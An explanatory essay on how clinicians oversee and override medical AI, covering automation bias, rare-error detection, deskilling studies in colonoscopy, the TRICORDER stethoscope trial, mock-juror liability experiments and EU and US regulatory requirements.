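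*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs from *systemic oversight*, in which people look for patterns across many cases and retrain the model or change how staff use it. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a radiologist may correct one report while someone else tracks whether the model is getting worse.

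The same approach could uncover the kind of AI bias that clinicians in Jabbour's study missed, such as diagnosing pneumonia too often in patients over 80, if the hospital checks enough older patients. Jabbour also recommended looking for such bias before deployment.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false alarms increased over time. They also report that 44.9% of the radiology AI devices in one analysis had received software updates. They propose rechecking a model after any change to it or its data, and setting limits in advance for when a hospital should restrict the system, return to an earlier version or suspend it. They acknowledge there is still little evidence that such governance reduces harm to patients.

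An update can also undermine a model's safeguards. The benchmark behind the traffic light and the range in which the knee system's answers should stay hidden each apply to a particular version of a model. After an update, the hospital would have to measure both again and replace any seeded errors that the new version no longer makes.

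## What months of use do to attention and skill

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, so they can't show whether people get better or worse at overriding an AI they use every day. When Schlicker and colleagues simulated a failing AI, they fitted its whole decline into 40 recordings. Over months, a doctor might learn where a system tends to go wrong and override it more accurately. The doctor might also check less carefully, lose the skill that checking depends on, or stop using the system.

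### Rare errors are easier to miss

A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but that leaves the person checking it with less to find. The table shows what a reviewer who checks 1,000 cases over 20 working days would encounter, supposing that they miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer:

| AI accuracy | Errors per month | How often one appears | Share missed | Errors that get through | Cases checked per error caught |
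|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | five a day | 20% | 20 | 13 |
| 99% | 10 | every two days | 30% | 3 | 143 |
| 99.9% | 1 | once a month | 50% | 0.5 | 2,000 |

At 99.9% accuracy, more than a third of months would contain no errors. A reviewer who stopped checking would let through only about one extra error every two months, and might never hear about those errors.

The miss rates in the table are invented, but psychologists have found this pattern in many visual searches and call it the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained radiologists and airport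 screeners are susceptible too. Making people wait before they answer did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

Inattention may explain much of why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The researchers could not control when people's minds wandered, so the evidence that mind wandering causes misses is weaker than the evidence that rarity does.

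Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites research in which people became more likely to call something a target as real targets grew rarer. The direction of the effect depended partly on whether they got feedback. A reviewer who reacted this way would start to see errors in correct AI output and override it too often.

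Checking less when errors are rare can also be a sensible use of time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts and, when told the true error rate, checked more as that rate rose. This suggests that reviewers can check less when errors are rare without being bored, though it isn't direct evidence about people.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that highly accurate output can take more work to verify, because people are especially likely to miss the few errors that remain. In the table, the work needed to catch one error rises steeply, while the number of errors that get through falls from 20 to 0.5. The more accurate AI is therefore still safer if the number of cases stays the same, but that number may grow. In the paper's example, an agency receives three times as many applications while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half.

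Planted errors, which hospitals can use to measure reviewers, might also help keep them alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a target. Adding 50 practice displays with feedback helped students find more of the ordinary targets, without a significant change in false alarms. In later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, and seemed to come from making targets feel more common. But adding 50 cases to every 250 gives reviewers a fifth more work. To raise the share of errors from 1% to 10%, a hospital would have to add 100 planted errors to every 1,000 cases.

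### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy is well suited to studying skill because it has a standard measure, the *adenoma detection rate*, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this rate to study 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

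In late 2021, the centres introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID, which marks possible polyps on the live video. In a trial that followed, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the system.

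| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were 31% lower.

The study's main weakness is that other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Some of these may have replaced screening appointments, so the doctors' total workload may not have risen as much. However, their patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and the researchers didn't know why more than a third of them had come. They also had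 no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors had hurried.

Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, which makes it harder to blame lost skill alone. Either dependence on the AI reduced detection more than its marks increased it, or something else lowered detection both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues argue from the same numbers that if AI makes doctors worse on the days they work without it, trials that compare the two kinds of day will exaggerate its benefit.

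van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job. With an AI watching for polyps, a doctor might concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. For override, though, those skills matter every day, because a doctor who finds fewer polyps alone will probably also find fewer of the ones the AI misses. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

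### Later studies found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with version 2 of GI Genius, a polyp detector that Medtronic sells, and then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

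| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its own baseline. The confidence intervals ran from 21% lower odds to 34% higher for the less experienced group, and from 24% lower to 12% higher for the experienced group. Neither range includes a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but the outcome measured in Norway would not show a decline if doctors missed only the smallest growths.

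The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. About 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Both results could be right if doctors look less carefully while they are used to having AI help and recover once it is permanently withdrawn.

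A Japanese study is evidence against even that temporary effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without AI, detection did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved in those rooms, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the study included no beginners and that developers of the AI were on the research team. Doctors could also have improved over three years for other reasons.

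Sánchez classed the evidence that AI erodes unaided skill as a "signal", meaning it rests on a single study or on designs open to other explanations. Together, the colonoscopy studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors look unlikely over the periods studied. They are weaker evidence about work in which AI replaces more of the task. An endoscopist with AI still steers the instrument and watches the screen, but a doctor who signs AI drafts may write hardly any reports from scratch.

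### Trainees who learn with AI

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that new endoscopists who had trained with AI later found more lesions without it than those who had trained unaided. This is the opposite of the concern that, while an experienced doctor can lose a skill, a trainee who always has AI might never acquire it. The study followed six doctors in Poland, three trained with ENDO-AID and three without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile lesions, which lie flat against the bowel wall (12.5% against 7.1%), and appeared to spend about a minute longer looking. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had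 taught them to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

The study included 6,000 patients but compared only six doctors, and it did not randomly assign them to a kind of training. Detection rates vary widely between doctors. Among the less experienced Norwegian doctors, they ranged from 22% to 46% before AI. A five-point gap between two groups of three could easily reflect differences between the individual doctors rather than their training.

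### When people stop using the tool

Long-term effects on attention and skill depend on people continuing to use the system, and many in the UK's TRICORDER trial did not. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive AI stethoscopes or continue as usual, as reported in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*. The device, made by Eko Health, records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then check for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease.

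After 12 months, practices with the AI-enabled stethoscope had not diagnosed more heart failure than the other practices (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports that detection of the other two conditions did not rise significantly either.

The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of about 13 each. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that five practices made 34% of the recordings and that nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the device by the twelfth month. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that 70% had either stopped using it or used it only infrequently.

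In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Mihir Kelshiker told Medcalf that use of the stethoscope declined in some practices because it added steps and did not fit well with electronic records. False alarms may have contributed, since two-thirds of the patients the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. Pillay contrasts this with EAGLE, a US trial in which nearly everyone used an AI that read heart traces automatically and sent alerts through the patient record.

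Patients whom doctors examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices. But StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), by the statistician Thomas Lumley, explains that this comparison is no longer randomised. Doctors chose whom to examine, and the analysis covered only about half of those patients. If doctors used the device mainly when they already suspected heart disease, the patients they examined would have more diagnoses even if the device didn't help detect disease.

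Declining use can also distort a hospital's acceptance figures. Suppose 50 clinicians accept 90% of an AI's suggestions and another 50 accept half, for an average of 70%. If 40 clinicians in the second group stop using the system, average acceptance among the remaining users rises to 83%, although nobody has become more trusting. To find out whether reliance is growing, the hospital would have to follow the same people over time and count those who stop using the system.

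Acceptance can also grow for reasons other than complacency. At Penda's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians left fewer warnings unresolved after the company sped up the software and coached them.

### What it costs to stay in practice

An AI reviewer preserves the most practice, because the professional makes a full judgment on every case before the AI comments. An AI second reader does the same for the person reading alongside it. When AI recommends an answer, professionals still look at each case but seldom have to reach an answer alone. When AI drafts reports as a first pass, they get the least practice at writing their own.

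AI that closes cases on a first pass has a more mixed effect on attention and skill. If the software in the PRAIM study had closed every mammogram it tagged normal, radiologists would have read 57% fewer mammograms, and the cancer rate among those they read would have risen from 6.7 to more than 15 per 1,000. They would have had less practice at recognising healthy breasts, but cancers might have been harder to overlook because they were less rare.

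Practising without AI takes time. Suppose a radiologist needs three minutes to check an AI draft and eight to read a scan and write the report unaided. For 1,000 scans a month, that is 50 hours with drafts and 133 without. Reading one scan in ten unaided would add about eight hours to the 50. If the AI then reviewed those scans, patients would still benefit from it, though settling disagreements would take some further time. In colonoscopy, a late check is less useful because the doctor may already have withdrawn the instrument.

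van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this is enough, because its doctors already worked without AI in almost half of their later examinations. If AI caused the fall in detection, regular AI-off days did not prevent it.

The letter also recommends auditing performance with and without AI separately. This would be slow for a single doctor, because reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it, each roughly as many as all 19 Polish doctors together performed in three months. A hospital would have to pool results across a department, and could then miss a decline in one doctor's skill.

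## Who is blamed, and what the law asks of the human

Hospitals and software companies usually describe an AI's output as advice that a doctor is free to reject. But if a doctor rejects it and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer can show a jury that the AI was right. A doctor who expects this may treat the advice as an instruction. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

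We can't yet tell from real verdicts whether these fears are justified. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that legal precedents are few and that most malpractice cases settle out of court. Researchers have therefore tested how members of the public judge invented cases.

### What mock jurors decided

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a case in which a patient or family was suing a radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Some read about a missed brain bleed in a stroke patient, and others about a missed lung cancer that led to the patient's death. They decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The AI was fictional, and the researchers varied what it had found and what participants learned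 about its error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
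| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Compared with having no AI, an AI flag that the radiologist had dismissed raised the share siding with the patient by 17 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. An AI that had made the same mistake as the radiologist gave little protection, since the differences from the no-AI group were small enough to be due to chance.

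Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case. The effects were smaller in the cancer case and, with about 136 people in each group, could be due to chance. Bernstein attributes the effects to people's tendency to think AI is nearly always right until told otherwise. This explanation fits the last row better than the third. In the third row, participants learned that the AI was very reliable when it gave an all-clear, so they may have concluded that a bleed it missed was hard to see.

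Jurors who know the AI's error rate may be more lenient without judging the case better. If half of an AI's flags are right, a flag is a strong reason to look again before giving a stroke patient a drug that can worsen bleeding. The AI-only flags in breast screening were much weaker evidence, since only about one in a hundred led to a recall that found cancer. A radiologist who dismissed one of those flags would have a better defence if the jury heard that figure.

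The team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working made a difference. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes an experiment with 282 people who read about the same missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist's wrong conclusion and the patient's brain damage were the same in both. When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved.

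Participants evidently gave the radiologist credit for forming an independent view, but the experiment did not cover cases in which the AI missed the finding too. The experiments comparing the two orders have not shown that answering first makes professionals more accurate, so a hospital could reduce its legal risk this way without missing fewer bleeds. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between reading time and liability that each practice has to settle for itself.

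None of these participants heard expert witnesses or deliberated with other jurors, both of which could change the result in a real trial.

### When the AI departs from usual care

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested a case about treatment in 2023 and 2024. A patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after a doctor consulted a fictional system called Oncology-AI about the dose of chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. Rearranging the ratings of the 1,202 US adults by the dose the patient received makes the AI's influence easier to see:

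| Dose the patient received | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised ratings by about 0.4 points for either dose. The paper emphasises that people judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally (5.16 and 5.03 in the table). A doctor who rejects nonstandard advice loses the AI's support but gains the protection of usual practice, and the two effects roughly cancel out. A doctor who rejects standard advice loses both the AI's support and that protection.

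German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the researchers also asked 248 German physicians. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too judged a doctor more harshly for giving the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice (5.3) than with its support (about 6.1). Replacing jurors with experts may therefore not remove the pressure to follow AI. However, these physicians worked at academic hospitals and may lack a court expert's forensic experience.

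### Why a doctor may defer against their own judgment

Suppose an AI flags a spot on a chest scan, and the radiologist examines it and puts the chance of cancer at one in 200. A follow-up scan would cost the patient the equivalent of $2,000 in money, time and worry. If the spot is cancer, the scan would prevent the harm of missing it, equivalent to $300,000. Ordering the scan takes $10 worth of the radiologist's time.

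The radiologist also has to consider a lawsuit. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* gives an average payment of $344,197 in radiology cases from 2010 to 2025. If one missed cancer in ten leads to a lawsuit, and the radiologist loses 78.7% of those, each miss costs the radiologist's side about $27,000 on average. The expected costs of the two choices are then:

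| Radiologist's choice | Cost to the patient | Cost to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Order the scan | $2,000 | $10 |
| Override the flag | $1,500 | $135 |

The patient would be better off with the override, but the radiologist would be better off ordering the scan. With these numbers, the scan is worthwhile for the patient only if the chance of cancer is above one in 150, but it is worthwhile for the radiologist if the chance is above about one in 2,700. Between those two points, a self-interested radiologist orders scans that patients would be better off without. Insurance usually covers the payment, but a lawsuit also takes up a doctor's time, harms their reputation and perhaps raises their premiums.

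Most of this conflict would exist without AI. At the 65.2% rate for the case with no AI, the expected cost of a wrong all-clear is $112, so harsher jurors add only $23. The flag may matter more because it leaves a record. Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the images, where a lawyer could later find them. If that doubled the chance of a lawsuit, the radiologist's expected cost of overriding the AI would rise to about $270. Baird said in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because, if they are wrong, "this will be used against you".

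Ordering tests mainly for legal protection is called *defensive medicine*, and Bernstein worries that AI will lead to more of it. Some deference to AI could do good. Clinicians in the Penda trial often failed to act fully on sound warnings, and fear of blame might have made them take these more seriously, though it would also make them follow false ones.

### How patients see the disagreement

A doctor may also lose a patient's confidence by contradicting an AI. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) report a 2024 experiment that asked 1,606 US adults to imagine receiving lung-cancer screening results. When a fictional AI system recommended immediate tests and the radiologist recommended another scan in six months, 47.9% of participants chose to wait, compared with 63% when a radiologist gave the same advice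 without AI.

Participants also rated the radiologist lower for recommending less testing than the AI, at 6.8 out of 10 compared with 7.5 when there was no AI. They did not rate the radiologist lower for recommending more testing than the AI. Even people who generally prefer to avoid medical treatment did not significantly favour the radiologist who recommended less. Patients' reactions therefore push doctors towards more tests, as jurors' reactions do.

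Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes a smaller experiment in which 135 adults had a short, live online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot. Participants found the recommendation more credible when CareBot agreed, but saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier when it disagreed. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike, and patients who know their doctor may react differently from people talking to a chatbot.

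Patients do not simply trust AI more than doctors, and a doctor's use of AI can lower their trust. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if a description mentioned that they used AI, even for administration. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, trust was highest when the doctor explicitly renounced AI. These participants were reacting to the idea of a doctor using AI, whereas people in the lung-screening experiment had a specific warning about their own health, which is much harder to ignore.

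The Penn State team suggests that doctors explain why the AI's output might differ from their own judgment, for example because its data came from people unlike the patient. This seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish based the term *moral crumple zone* on the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

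One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that accounts of pilot error paid too little attention to how automation had left the crew with little practice for such an emergency.

Formal override rights can have a similar effect in medicine. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins wrote that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, because physicians appear to control how the technology is used.

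There is a serious argument for making the professional liable, however. The radiologist can look at the image and is often the last person who could stop the mistake. If someone else always paid for missed cancers, the radiologist would have less reason to look carefully after an AI had called a scan clear. The mock-jury results suggest that radiologists still have this incentive, because they got little protection from an AI that had missed the same finding. In Skitka's experiments, students also made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy.

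Liability can encourage attention only if the person had a fair chance of catching the error. In Bettelheim's example, AI triage misjudges how sick a patient is, and the attending doctor doesn't know. Punishing that doctor would not have made anyone look at the patient sooner. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them real power to prevent it.

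Even people who could have intervened may stop paying attention. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road. US crash investigators found that the safety operator had been distracted by a phone, but they also faulted Uber for poor supervision and for failing to address automation complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The threat of blame had not kept the operator watching the road. Bainbridge's doubts about long periods of monitoring apply even to people who could go to prison for a lapse.

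### Proposals to move the liability

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of an AI product to be held responsible for any harm the product causes.

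Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the association's framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. These clauses can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues. Without limits on them, a hospital could have to pay even when the law makes the vendor liable.

Disclosing an AI's error rate might help doctors even without a legal shield, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew it. If a shield covered a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation but not one who mistakenly rejected a right one, it would make deferring to the AI even safer for the doctor. A law meant to protect professional judgment would need to cover reasonable overrides too.

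Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI performs. But hospitals decide how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour and whether to install an update, so they control some causes of error. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that who is responsible varies from case to case.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and lets an injured person claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. This makes the manufacturer another possible defendant, but a doctor can still be liable for their own negligence.

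### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. High-risk AI includes software for hiring, software for deciding who gets public benefits, and many diagnostic tools. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

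Awareness is a weak safeguard, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the AI, but it does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch or require companies to measure that share. Its strictest rule covers AI that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Even this rule does not require anyone to measure how often two people catch a false match.

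Under Article 26, the organisation using the AI must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, conclude that hospitals should start training staff now, and cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. A hospital could document this training and still not know whether its radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. It could measure that directly by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch.

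In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules were originally due to become enforceable in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in medical devices. Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the date for the high-risk rules.

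An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for some contracts, for decisions authorised by law and for explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

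A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

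The judgment's test is how people actually use a score, which is more demanding than requiring that someone have the power to override it. But the test measures the score's influence, not the quality of the final decision. A bank whose staff overrode accurate scores at random might look more compliant while treating its customers worse.

### What US regulators require

A 2016 US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not "rely primarily" on them when deciding about a patient. For example, a program that recommends a drug might show the guideline and test results it used. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that automation bias is more likely in urgent situations, when a clinician may have no time for this review.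 The agency relaxed its guidance in January 2026, for example by tolerating software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

The condition concerns whether a clinician can carry out the review. A company does not have to show that clinicians actually do so or that they catch mistakes when they do. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so the AI in the mock-jury cases would have needed to meet the FDA's rules for devices.

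Some of those rules come closer to requiring a test of override. For several types of software that help radiologists find or diagnose disease, companies must test whether the software improves radiologists' performance. These studies measure radiologists and AI working together, as they would in a clinic. But average performance can improve even if radiologists make some errors with the AI that they would have avoided on their own, so a regulator interested in override would need separate figures for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

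The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and to avoid post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Studies done before approval cannot show how well clinicians catch errors after a year of daily use, so the FDA would need some post-sale monitoring to find out.
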